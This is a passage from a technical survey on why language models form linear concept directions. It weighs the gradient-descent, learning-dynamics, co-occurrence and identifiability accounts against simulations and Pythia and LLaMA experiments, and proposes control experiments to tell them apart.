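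The survey separates two kinds of claim that researchers often conflate: that a feature has become linearly readable in the internal vector (formation), and that the network relies on that representation to produce its output (use). A probe can support only a claim about formation. To support a claim about use, a researcher has to intervene on the representation and check that the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

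The distinction gives a way to test the linear-reader account. Under that account, directions form because later layers use them, so a concept that the network never uses should have no particular tendency to be linear. Under the co-occurrence account, a concept becomes linear if it is a strong pattern in the text, whether or not later layers use it. A concept with strongly parallel vectors would decide against the linear-reader account if removing it left the model's predictions unchanged across a wide range of inputs.

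## Training on artificial data with known hidden concepts

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in ordinary text, so Jiang and colleagues generated artificial data from their own model of hidden concepts, in which they set every probability.

### The procedure

The experiment starts with a random graph. Its nodes are m yes-or-no concepts, and its arrows show which concepts influence which. The experiment then draws each concept's probabilities at random between 0.3 and 0.7. If royalty influences gender, for example, it draws three numbers: the probability of being royal, the probability of being male if royal, and the probability of being male if not royal.

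Sampling from the graph gives strings of m values. Each full string represents a next token, just as "king" represents the concepts royal and male. To make a context, the program hides a random subset of the values, and the model predicts the full string from the rest. With seven concepts there are 2⁷ = 128 tokens and 3⁷ = 2,187 contexts, because each concept in a context is yes, no or hidden.

The model stores one m-dimensional vector for each context and one for each token, and passes their inner products through a softmax. It has no layers in the usual sense. Nothing in the input indicates that two strings share a value, so a common direction for gender can only come from training. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They then averaged the cosine similarities between concept vectors for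 the same concept, within the unembeddings, within the embeddings, and between the two.

### The results

| Setting | Concepts | Unembeddings | Embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts, stochastic gradient descent | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| | 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| | 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| | 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| All contexts, Adam | 3 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
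| | 4 | 0.972 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| | 5 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| | 6 | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| | 7 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| At most 50 masks | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| At most 100 masks | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Some combinations missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Some combinations missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

Each figure is the average of between 10 and 100 runs, with standard errors of 0.016 or less. With every context available, parallelism is close to 1 in all three columns. In the runs with seven concepts, parallelism rose quickly as the loss fell. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, gives slightly lower values.

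A mask is a choice of which concepts to hide. Ten concepts allow 1,024 masks, and training on no more than 50 of them did little harm. But this restriction is mild. The gradient-descent account predicts problems when no context reveals one concept without also revealing another. If each concept has an even chance of being hidden, about a quarter of masks, or about 12 of 50, would reveal gender and hide royalty. A harder test would always hide or reveal the two concepts together, which should make their directions depend on each other.

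The largest drop in parallelism came from removing some combinations of concepts, so that some strings never occurred. Real vocabularies have such gaps too. English, for example, has no single word for most combinations of properties. The unembeddings stayed fairly parallel, but parallelism among the embeddings fell to 0.777 with ten concepts and 0.551 with twelve.

Jiang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is too little training, because the number of contexts grows quickly with the number of concepts. Twelve concepts allow 531,441 contexts, nine times as many as ten. This would also explain why the embeddings were affected more than the unembeddings. The softmax compares every token on every training example, so each example adjusts all the unembeddings, but a context's embedding changes only when that context comes up. The other possible cause is that missing combinations create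 new zero probabilities. If the data contain no pregnant men, a context that reveals "pregnant" but not gender still rules out "male", so the embedding difference for pregnancy also carries information about gender. Longer training would distinguish the two causes, since it should close the gap only if too little training is the cause.

### How much a random graph changes

Random graphs usually make concepts depend on one another. For example, if the probability of being male is 0.6 among royals and 0.4 among commoners, the odds of being male are 2.25 times as high among royals. The log-odds theorem assumes that these odds are equal, but linear representations formed even when they were not, so linearity does not require constant log-odds in the data.

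This finding is narrower than it looks, because the random graphs change the data very little. Let p(d) be the probability that the revealed concepts take the values shown in context d. For every graph,

p(c | d) = p(c) / p(d) if string c agrees with d, and 0 otherwise.

The graph affects a token's odds only through p(c), the token's overall frequency. It doesn't affect which tokens a context rules out. The odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore the same in every context that allows both. In real text, context shifts the odds by degrees. For example, a sentence about a long dress makes "queen" more likely without ruling out "king".

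The same formula explains why directions in the simulations were nearly perpendicular even for concepts connected in the graph. The proof by Jiang and colleagues that unrelated concepts get perpendicular directions covers only unconnected concepts, where revealing one leaves the odds for the other unchanged. Under the formula, revealing a further concept never changes the odds for a fixed pair of tokens as long as both remain possible, whether or not the graph connects the concepts.

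The number of dimensions is a more serious limitation. Suppose a model has two dimensions for two concepts, and the strings yes-yes and no-no each have probability 0.35, while yes-no and no-yes each have 0.15. To fit the contexts that reveal one or both concepts, the model must place the four tokens at the corners of a quadrilateral, with yes-yes opposite no-no. When the context reveals nothing, yes-yes and no-no should both score higher than the other two tokens. But a score is a linear function of position, so the point where the diagonals cross would need both a high score, because it lies between yes-yes and no-no, and a low score, because it lies between yes-no and no-yes. This is impossible, so a two-dimensional model cannot learn these probabilities, however long it trains.

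In the main simulations, the space had exactly as many dimensions as there were concepts, so the models may have ignored some of the dependence between concepts because they had too few dimensions to represent it. The log-odds theorem concerns the odds a model has learned, which could have been nearly constant even where the true odds were not. Jiang and colleagues do not report the learned odds. The co-occurrence account offers a similar explanation, since a model with too few dimensions represents only the strongest patterns, which here are probably the concepts themselves.

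Further runs only reduced the number of dimensions, which made the vectors somewhat less aligned, by an amount that Jiang and colleagues describe as not significant. Adding dimensions would be a better test. For m concepts, a model with 2ᵐ − 1 dimensions (127 for seven concepts) has room for every pattern across the tokens, including all interactions. If parallelism stayed near 1 in such a model, a shortage of dimensions could not explain it.

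### The theorem that followed the simulations

Jiang and colleagues write that they looked for a cause other than matching log-odds because they saw linearity in randomly generated graphs. They identified gradient descent as that cause. Their theorem therefore explains a result they already had, and the high parallelism among unembeddings is not a risky prediction of the gradient-descent account.

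The reason why the theorem also aligns embedding differences with unembedding differences is easy to follow. Let u be the unembedding difference for a concept and v the embedding difference. Learning near-zero probabilities amounts to making u·v very large, which in simplified form means reducing the loss L = exp(−u·v). With step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the vectors to

u + ηL·v and v + ηL·u.

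Adding and subtracting these shows that each step multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum grows while the difference shrinks, so u and v turn towards the same direction. If they have equal lengths, their cosine similarity is 0.8 once the sum is three times as long as the difference, and 0.98 once it is ten times as long.

The simulation results match this, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.99 when all contexts were available. A language model trained on real text provides a stronger test. According to Jiang and colleagues, earlier studies of such models had not explored how embeddings and unembeddings align.

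### Tests in LLaMA-2

The translation test in LLaMA-2 covered the language pairs French-Spanish, French-German, English-French and German-Spanish. Jiang and colleagues drew 150 random samples of translated passages from books and removed very short and very long ones. For every pair, the average context difference aligned best with unembedding differences for the same or related languages.

The experiments used absolute cosine similarity, which ignores the sign. The theorem predicts that the two differences point the same way, but this measure would also count opposite directions as a success.

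A second test used the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that differ in only one or two words. In one pair, "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so" ends in either "weak" or "heavy". Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the two contexts' vectors with the difference between the two words' vectors. Matching pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.042 and a maximum of 0.161. When they compared the contexts from one pair with the words from another, the average was 0.011 and the maximum was 0.081.

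The gap between 0.042 and 0.011 is probably not due to chance, although Jiang and colleagues give neither the number of pairs nor a standard error. With 50 independent pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average would rarely shift by more than 0.005 by chance. But 0.042 is still a tiny alignment, equivalent to an angle of 87.6 degrees. The component of either vector along the other accounts for only about 0.2% of its squared length.

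There is also a simpler reason to expect a positive value. For two contexts x₁ and x₀ and two tokens y₁ and y₀, the softmax formula gives

(f(x₁) − f(x₀))·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = ln [p(y₁ | x₁) / p(y₀ | x₁)] − ln [p(y₁ | x₀) / p(y₀ | x₀)].

The left side is positive whenever y₁ is more likely relative to y₀ after x₁ than after x₀. In the translation test, this means only that the model gives Spanish words a higher relative probability after Spanish text. In the Winograd test, it means that a word becomes relatively more likely once it has appeared, which is common in real text. Any softmax model that predicts text well should get the correct sign in both tests, whether it was trained by gradient descent or another method.

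Only the size of the cosine can test the theorem, and it is far below the predicted limit of 1. The complexity of natural language or a limited training run could explain the gap, so the Winograd result is compatible with the gradient-descent account but is very weak evidence for it.

Comparing the Winograd contexts with averaged directions for 27 concepts gave some higher cosines. The highest, 0.311, was between a pair of contexts differing in "woman" and "baby" and the male-to-female direction, which is a poor match in meaning. Contexts differing in "wide" and "narrow" had a cosine of 0.309 with the small-to-big direction, and those differing in "short" and "tall" had 0.303. These are the three highest values from all the comparisons, so they are not typical.

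### Recovering hidden concepts from next-token prediction

Later theories ask whether the data determine a model's internal vectors, apart from changes that make no difference to its predictions. Statisticians call this identifiability. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text with hidden concepts that may depend on one another in any way. Unlike Jiang's model, theirs doesn't require each token to reveal the full combination of concepts behind it. Under several conditions they derive

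f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists ln p(c | x) for every combination of concepts c, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. A context's embedding is then a linear function of the log-probabilities that the context gives to the possible combinations.

This formula alone does not imply that concept vectors are parallel. Liu and colleagues reach that conclusion for contexts that almost determine every concept. They argue that the concepts are then nearly independent, so the log-probability of a combination is a sum with one term per concept.

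The argument also needs an assumption about very unlikely combinations. Suppose a context settles "royal" and "male", and gives each combination with one wrong concept a small probability ε. Let L = ln(1/ε), and order the combinations as royal male, royal female, common male, common female. If the combination with both concepts wrong has probability ε², the change in ℓ(x) from female to male is (L, −L, L, −L) in both royal and common contexts. If its probability is instead ε, the change is (L, −L, 0, 0) in royal contexts and (0, 0, L, −L) in common ones. These two changes are perpendicular, so the concept vectors will not be parallel unless A happens to remove the difference.

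Liu and colleagues justify near-independence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely combinations, even though they dominate the logarithms in ℓ(x), so it can shrink to zero in both cases.

Liu and colleagues' simulation does not settle the matter because it measures probe accuracy, not parallelism. They drew random graphs with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and converted each combination of concepts into a set of observed yes-or-no variables. They trained a network with three layers of 256 units to predict one masked variable from the others, then used a linear probe to predict the concepts from the network's output. The probe's accuracy rose with the number of observed variables. They report consistent results with four to eight concepts and graphs of differing density.

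Accuracy may have risen simply because more observed variables give more information about the concepts, which would help any good method of reading them, linear or not. The probe's task was also easy, because three concepts have only eight combinations and a linear probe on 256 units can usually fit any labelling of so few points. A stricter test would train the probe on some combinations and test it on others, or measure the angles between concept vectors.

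In language models, Liu and colleagues compared the directions of 27 concepts with the weights of probes trained on the same word pairs. In both LLaMA-2 and the Pythia models, each probe matched its own concept's direction and was nearly perpendicular to the others. The theory predicts these results, but they would be likely without it, because a probe trained to separate two groups of vectors normally points from one group towards the other, and unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

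Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study which linear properties all models with the same next-token probabilities must share, without making assumptions about hidden concepts. They prove that an invertible linear transformation relates the vectors of any two such models within the part of the space that affects predictions. Outside that part, the vectors can differ in any way.

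The softmax identity implies that gender vectors can be parallel only if their log-odds are proportional across all contexts. Marconato and colleagues prove that proportional log-odds also guarantee parallel vectors, within the part of the space that affects predictions. If the vectors are parallel in this sense in one model, they are parallel in every model that makes the same predictions, but when they aren't parallel, the angle between them can differ from model to model.

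Language models appear to be more regular than this result requires. Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot a model's vectors along the directions in which the vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside the relevant part of the space would hide this pattern without changing any prediction. Such distortions must therefore be small in practice, and matching the probabilities doesn't explain why. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may have too few dimensions to allow distortions, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours models without them. The gradient-descent account is one proposal about how the training algorithm could do this.

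### A control without zero probabilities

The gradient-descent theorem relies on some probabilities being zero. Such zeros occur throughout the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, because revealing a concept's value rules out every token that conflicts with it. Testing whether these zeros cause the linearity requires data in which every concept value has a nonzero probability in every context.

Marconato and colleagues note that a softmax model cannot exactly represent data in which some tokens have zero probability. The program that generates the data could avoid these zeros by showing the wrong value with some probability ε whenever a context reveals a concept. If ε is 10%, a context that shows "male" makes male tokens more likely, but every female token stays possible. A softmax model with enough dimensions can then represent the data exactly, and its scores settle at finite values.

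*Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations* (Jiang, 2025) presents the 2024 simulations again, and its lists of tables and figures include no such control.

The expected result can be worked out for the two-concept example above, where the matching strings have probability 0.35 and the others 0.15. Write λ for ln((1 − ε)/ε), the amount by which revealing a value shifts the log-odds. The correct scores form a table with nine contexts and four tokens. Its patterns are one for each concept, with strength √6·λ, and one for their interaction, with strength 2.54. If gradient descent starts from very small weights and takes very small steps, it divides each pattern equally between embeddings and unembeddings. The squared length of each part of an unembedding is then proportional to its strength, which gives

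parallelism = (λ − 1.04) / (λ + 1.04).

| Chance that a revealed value is wrong (ε) | λ | Expected parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.86 |

Parallelism approaches 1 as ε approaches zero, as the gradient-descent account predicts, but very slowly. Even when a revealed value is wrong one time in a million, parallelism is still 0.86.

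The experiment should also include independent concepts. These have no interaction pattern, so the log-odds account predicts a parallelism of 1 at every level of ε. The experiment should also compare a model with two dimensions to one with at least three. A two-dimensional model would probably keep the two concept patterns and drop the weaker interaction pattern, which would make the concept vectors nearly parallel even without zero probabilities.

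Dependent concepts in three or more dimensions are the informative case. If parallelism fell to about 0.36 when ε was 10% and rose again as ε shrank, that would be good evidence that near-zero probabilities drive the linearity. If it fell only when the model had spare dimensions, and stayed low in that model even with true zeros restored, the high values in the original simulations would be due more to a shortage of dimensions. A value near 1 in every condition would count against both explanations. It would also mean the model had failed to learn the correct odds, because the exact condition of Marconato and colleagues rules out parallel concept vectors in any model that fits these data.

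## When linear directions form during training

Measuring parallelism only at the end of training rarely distinguishes the gradient-descent account from the learning-dynamics account, because both are consistent with a value close to 1. Measuring it repeatedly during training can distinguish them better, because any fall in parallelism should be temporary under the gradient-descent account but could be permanent under the learning-dynamics account.

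### Why parallelism can rise and then fall

Yang and colleagues' model is a linear network with one hidden layer, and its two concepts are shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The interaction part has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the opposite sign for blue squares and red circles. They call the shape part the signal mode and the interaction part the noise mode.

The strength λ of a part is its squared size across the dataset, and ν is again the ratio of interaction strength to shape strength. For inputs, targets and hidden vectors alike,

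parallelism = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

If νx = 0.25 in the inputs and νy = 0.04 in the targets, the inputs have a parallelism of 0.6 and the targets 0.92.

The loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on large output weights, and a constant γ sets how light the penalty is. If the output layer is always at its optimum, each part of the hidden vectors grows independently of the others:

dλ/dt = 2γ·x·y·λ / (1 + γλ)²,

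where x and y are the strengths of that part in the inputs and the targets.

While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to x·y. In the example, this product is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 times as large for the interaction part as for the shape part. The interaction part therefore grows at one hundredth of the rate, and parallelism heads towards 1. Once a part is strong, the output layer can already read it well, so making it stronger barely lowers the loss. Its growth slows until λ is proportional to √(x·y·t). The ratio of interaction to shape then settles at √(νx·νy) = 0.1. Putting this ratio into the formula for parallelism gives the rule for final parallelism introduced earlier, the final-value law. Here it comes to

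α = (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.82.

Parallelism overshoots because the interaction part falls far behind during the exponential phase and partly catches up afterwards. Yang and colleagues prove that if νx·νy lies between 0 and 1, parallelism in any network that starts below its final value passes that value once, reaches a single peak, and then approaches the final value from above.

If either ratio is zero, the final value is 1, so parallelism cannot overshoot it. This is the case in ordinary classification. For example, a network with one output for shape and another for colour has targets with no interaction part, so both accounts predict perfect final parallelism. Distinguishing the accounts requires targets with an interaction part. Next-token prediction may well have such targets, because each target is a token drawn from a probability distribution rather than a label designed to be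 clean.

### Why small initial weights keep parallelism near 1

The size of the initial weights affects the height and length of the peak but not the final value. The table below shows the exact solution for the same example, in a network whose hidden vectors start at the inputs' parallelism of 0.6. The starting strength is the initial value of γλ for the shape part. One unit of time is how long the shape part would take to grow by a factor of 2.7 from very small weights.

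| Starting strength | Highest parallelism | Time to reach 0.95 | Time spent above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | Never | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | Never | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 5 | 520 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 2 | 850 |
| 0.0001 | Above 0.9999 | 2 | 1,440 |

With small initial weights, the shape part reaches a useful size within a few units of time. The interaction part starts even smaller and grows a hundred times more slowly, so it remains negligible for hundreds of units. Shrinking the initial weights means the interaction part has to grow more, so the time spent near 1 increases with the logarithm of the reduction.

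Parallelism returns to its final value even more slowly. With a starting strength of 0.01, it rises past 0.95 after two units but takes about 7,700 units to fall to 0.85. Someone who stopped training after 500 units would conclude that the representation was almost perfectly linear and stable.

The values near 1 in Jiang and colleagues' simulations could therefore be either a permanent limit or a long plateau. The learning-dynamics account is compatible with both, so it is hard to refute with a high value unless the experimenter also knows how large the initial weights were and how long the plateau should last.

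The assumption about the output layer matters most at the start of training, when parallelism is rising. Yang and colleagues checked it on artificial data by comparing their idealised network with an ordinary one, whose two layers trained at the same rate and whose output layer started at zero. Over 12 random seeds, parallelism peaked early in the idealised network. It followed a different course in the ordinary network until the output layer caught up, and then the two networks were close. They conclude that the assumption is a good approximation late in training but not in the earliest stage.

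### Tests in image networks

Yang and colleagues tested convolutional networks on images from 3dshapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes. Each image showed a red or blue cube or sphere, with the floor and wall colours and the object's size and orientation varied at random. The targets included an interaction component whose strength the researchers set.

The test of initial weights used small ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input. Each network had two blocks, and training used 1,000 images per class, a νy of 0.01 and 50 passes through the data. The variance of the initial weights took four values from 0.03 to 30, with 20 random seeds at each. The highest parallelism during training was lower when the initial weights were larger, as the theory predicts. Other runs, also with 20 seeds, agreed with the theory's predictions about depth.

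In all of these cases, the networks followed the predicted trends, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether parallelism ended at the value the final-value law predicts. That law is exact only for linear networks, and their extension to ReLU networks gives different final values.

The trend with initial weights also does little to distinguish between the accounts. In the gradient-descent account, the concept vectors turn towards a shared direction only once their learned part is larger than their random initial part. Larger initial weights would delay this, so a lower maximum within 50 passes is also consistent with that account.

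The network mentioned earlier, whose parallelism fell and levelled off well below 1, is more informative. This simpler convolutional network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers before its output, and was trained for 100 passes with a νy of 0.125. Its curve is an average over five seeds. However, the learning rate shrank a hundredfold over the run, which would flatten any curve towards the end, so the plateau may not be the network's true final value. Continuing the run at a constant learning rate would show whether parallelism stays level, keeps falling or recovers.

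Even a permanent fall in this network would not refute the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, because the network was trained on finite numerical targets and the theorem concerns the softmax loss. No one has tested both theories under the same loss, so the conflict between them is still partly a difference between losses.

### The order in which networks learn concepts

Theories based on co-occurrence also predict timing, but mostly which concepts come first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average. Singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns, each pairing a group of tokens with the contexts that favour them. A pattern's singular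 value measures its strength.

This analysis underlies the earlier prediction that a pattern twice as strong takes half as long to learn with a squared-error loss. If the initial weights are very small, the network also learns each pattern fairly abruptly. Word2vec-like models seem to behave similarly. According to Yang and colleagues, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves the training dynamics of such a model and finds that it learns the eigenvectors of a table approximating the PMI one after another.

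Under this rule, parallelism overshoots its final value when a concept has a weaker interaction part. Suppose the gender pattern has strength 4 and the interaction between gender and royalty has strength 1. If the network learns gender at time T, it learns the interaction at 4T. Between those times, king minus queen is nearly parallel to man minus woman because the vectors contain almost no interaction part. After 4T, parallelism falls to (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The network here trains word vectors and context vectors together, so parallelism can rise and then fall even if the output layer is not always at its optimum.

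When the table contains no interaction pattern, as Korchinski and colleagues assume for the logarithm of co-occurrence, nothing causes parallelism to fall. Each concept's parallelism should rise from near zero, where random initial vectors leave it, to a high value and stay there. It should rise earlier for strong concepts than for weak ones. If a researcher had measured the concepts' strengths in the text beforehand, this order would be a risky prediction.

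The experiments so far test a looser version. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Some attributes fit all the animals or all the plants, while others fit only a few species. After 20 passes through the data, the model could separate contexts that call for any animal from those that call for any plant. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

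This model used the softmax loss, and experiments support the order for that loss but no proof exists. The result also concerns the model's predictions, not the angles between its internal vectors. A model could learn to predict animals before fish without representing either concept in parallel directions. Broad categories have more words and contexts, so many different learning methods would probably learn them first.

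Another difficulty is that the patterns differ from the concepts people usually test. On simplified versions of two text collections, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that individual patterns often had no clear meaning. They found recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or proper names, when they sorted words by whether they scored positive or negative on each of the five to seven strongest patterns. Gender or tense may therefore be spread over several patterns that the network learns at different times. To predict when gender becomes linear, a researcher would have to work out how much each pattern contributes to the gender difference.

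In an earlier study, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) found that a recurrent language model, an older design that reads text one word at a time, learned parts of speech before topics. They tracked the model with SVCCA, which measures how similar two sets of internal vectors are, even when they come from different networks or different stages of training. During training, the model's recurrent layers grew more similar to those of a network trained to label parts of speech, while its embedding layers grew less similar.

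Parts of speech divide the whole vocabulary into a few large groups, so they could plausibly form stronger patterns than topics. But the study came out seven years before the analysis by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, so explaining its result by singular values now means fitting the explanation to a known fact. The explanation would be better supported if someone computed the strengths of both kinds of pattern in the original training text and found that those for parts of speech were stronger.

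### A test with the softmax loss

The same table can be used to compare predictions under the loss that language models use. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues analysed where softmax training ends if each context's embedding can take any value and the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. The vectors grow without limit, but their directions converge. These directions depend only on which tokens can follow which contexts, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that factorising their table of possible tokens approximates them well.

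Take the artificial data of Jiang and colleagues with two concepts, so that the tokens are king, queen, man and woman, and each of the nine contexts reveals or hides royalty and gender. The table then has three patterns. Royalty and gender each have strength √3, and their interaction has strength 1. The squared length of each part of an unembedding is proportional to its strength, so the parallelism of the gender vectors should end at

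(√3 − 1) / (√3 + 1) = 0.27.

This is far below the value of 1 that the gradient-descent account predicts. The interaction part appears because a context that reveals "royal" and "male" makes queen, man and woman equally impossible. The smallest vectors that separate possible tokens from impossible ones give these three tokens the same score, which requires an interaction part. Purely additive scores would put woman, which is wrong on both concepts, twice as far below king as queen, which is wrong on one. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues does not cover this situation because it treats one concept at a time.

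Their simulations do not settle the question either, because the models had no spare dimensions for an interaction pattern. If parallelism in a model with four or more dimensions stayed near 1 through very long training with plain gradient descent, the calculation from the table would be wrong. A lasting fall towards 0.27 would show that the gradient-descent theorem, which covers an isolated subproblem, does not extend to the full task, even with the softmax loss and true zero probabilities.

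Such a run would have to be long, because scores under a softmax loss grow only with the logarithm of training time. It would also have to omit weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step and would stop the vectors from growing without limit.

### A truth direction that forms after memorisation

Networks can also learn a concept that no single word expresses. For example, linear probes on many language models can separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises one false statement can better predict the next statement.

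As evidence that text has this property, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Only 2.1% of the events marked with certainty were marked as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked that way about twice as often as if such events were scattered at random.

Each example in their artificial corpus consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from 512 possibilities. No individual word indicates truth, so the only clue to whether the second attribute will be correct is whether the first one was.

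Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on this corpus, with ρ = 0.99, and fitted linear probes throughout training. Within about 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false examples. Truth abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first statement.

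The gap is easier to understand from what each step saves. Knowing the right attribute out of 512 saves almost nine bits of prediction loss whenever the statement is true. Knowing whether the example is true saves at most

−ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average when there are many attributes, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.08 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. Separation did come later as ρ rose, though it still appeared at 0.999. This fits the general idea that networks learn the most useful patterns first, but Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the delay.

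One proposed mechanism comes from a simplified model with fixed, equal attention to every earlier word. The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and compares it with the attribute in the text. In a true example the two largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than in a false example, where both remain. Layer normalisation then divides each vector by its length.

Suppose every vector has one coordinate equal to 1, and the rest of the vector has length 1 in true examples and 2 in false ones. After normalisation, the constant coordinate becomes 1/√2 = 0.71 for true examples and 1/√5 = 0.45 for false ones, so a probe can separate them with a threshold between those values. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model, no linear probe can separate all the examples before normalisation. In the trained one-layer network, probes also did no better than guessing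 the majority class until after normalisation.

The linear-reader account does not easily explain this case, because the model has no later layer that needs to read truth along a direction. Normalisation makes the scores larger in true examples, which directly makes the prediction more confident, and the same step produces the linear direction as a by-product. The co-occurrence account in its usual form does not cover the case either, because truth depends on the combination of subject and attribute, not on any single word.

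One prediction of the simplified model also failed. In theory and in simulation, the simplified model develops a truth direction even when every training example is true (ρ = 1), but the fully trained network, which learned its own attention, developed none. Ravfogel and colleagues then showed that, on true examples, the gradient shifts attention towards the current subject and away from the earlier statement, so the network loses the information it would need to detect a falsehood. This post hoc explanation is reasonable, but they acknowledge that it doesn't account for why the direction still forms when attention is trainable and ρ is slightly below 1.

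The sequence of memorisation followed by separation was more robust. It appeared again in small transformers trained on short factual sentences in English, where the experimenters paired true statements with true ones and false with false. The speed of memorisation barely varied between runs, but the timing of the later drop in confidence after false statements varied considerably. These models had ordinary feed-forward layers as well as attention, so the sequence does not require the simplified architecture, though it still depends on training text in which statements are deliberately paired by truth value.

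All of these experiments measure probe accuracy, not parallelism. In the English experiments, each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the results cannot show whether the vector from false to true points the same way for workplaces as for birthplaces.

### Truth in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable. Linear probes separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding the average difference between the vectors for true and false sentences at one layer tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. These results support the idea that the model tracks truthfulness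 and uses it, but they don't show when the direction formed because the model had already been trained.

To study when linear directions form during training, the researchers used Pythia-6.9B, from a family of models for which EleutherAI published copies saved throughout training. Each test input contained four factual statements, and those before the last were either all true or all false. At each saved step, the researchers measured how often the model completed the last fact correctly and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true. They also measured how much more uncertain the model was after false statements, as a difference in entropy. The probe's score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

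| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 | 0.565 |
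| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see signs of the two phases in Pythia, with memorisation jumping early and the other two measures rising more gradually. The phases are much less separated than in the artificial corpus. Pythia had learned half of its eventual share of facts by step 5,000, and the probe was halfway from guessing to its final score by step 10,000. The second milestone therefore took twice as many steps as the first, compared with more than seven times as many in the artificial corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training.

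Even the factor of two is uncertain. An untrained network should score about 0.5, so a value of 0.383 at step 0 suggests that errors of 0.1 are possible, and the drop at step 130,000 could be similar noise. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that the proposed mechanism, layer normalisation, creates the separation in Pythia. Instead, the separation built up gradually across many layers.

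The Pythia measurements cannot show whether parallelism overshoots, because they too rely on a probe's score. A researcher could check this by computing the parallelism of gender, tense and other concepts from the unembeddings in each saved copy of the model, and seeing whether it falls and stays down for any of them. Pythia was trained on the softmax loss, so the difference in losses could not explain a lasting fall, which would be hard to reconcile with the gradient-descent account.

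## Changing the loss, the optimiser and the activation function

An ablation can show which part of the training setup causes parallelism to rise, by training two versions of a network that differ only in that part and comparing their parallelism. Measuring parallelism during an ordinary training run shows only when it rises. The log-odds and gradient-descent accounts both depend on the softmax loss, so they predict that changing the loss can change parallelism. The learning-dynamics account predicts that the activation function, the non-linear function applied to each entry of a vector, also matters.

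### How to run the comparison

The two versions need the same data and architecture and, where possible, the same initial weights. It is better to compare them at equal performance than after the same number of steps, because one version may learn faster and parallelism may stay near 1 for a long time before it falls. If the versions use different losses, the loss values have different units, so the experimenter has to match another measure, such as accuracy or, in artificial data, the distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

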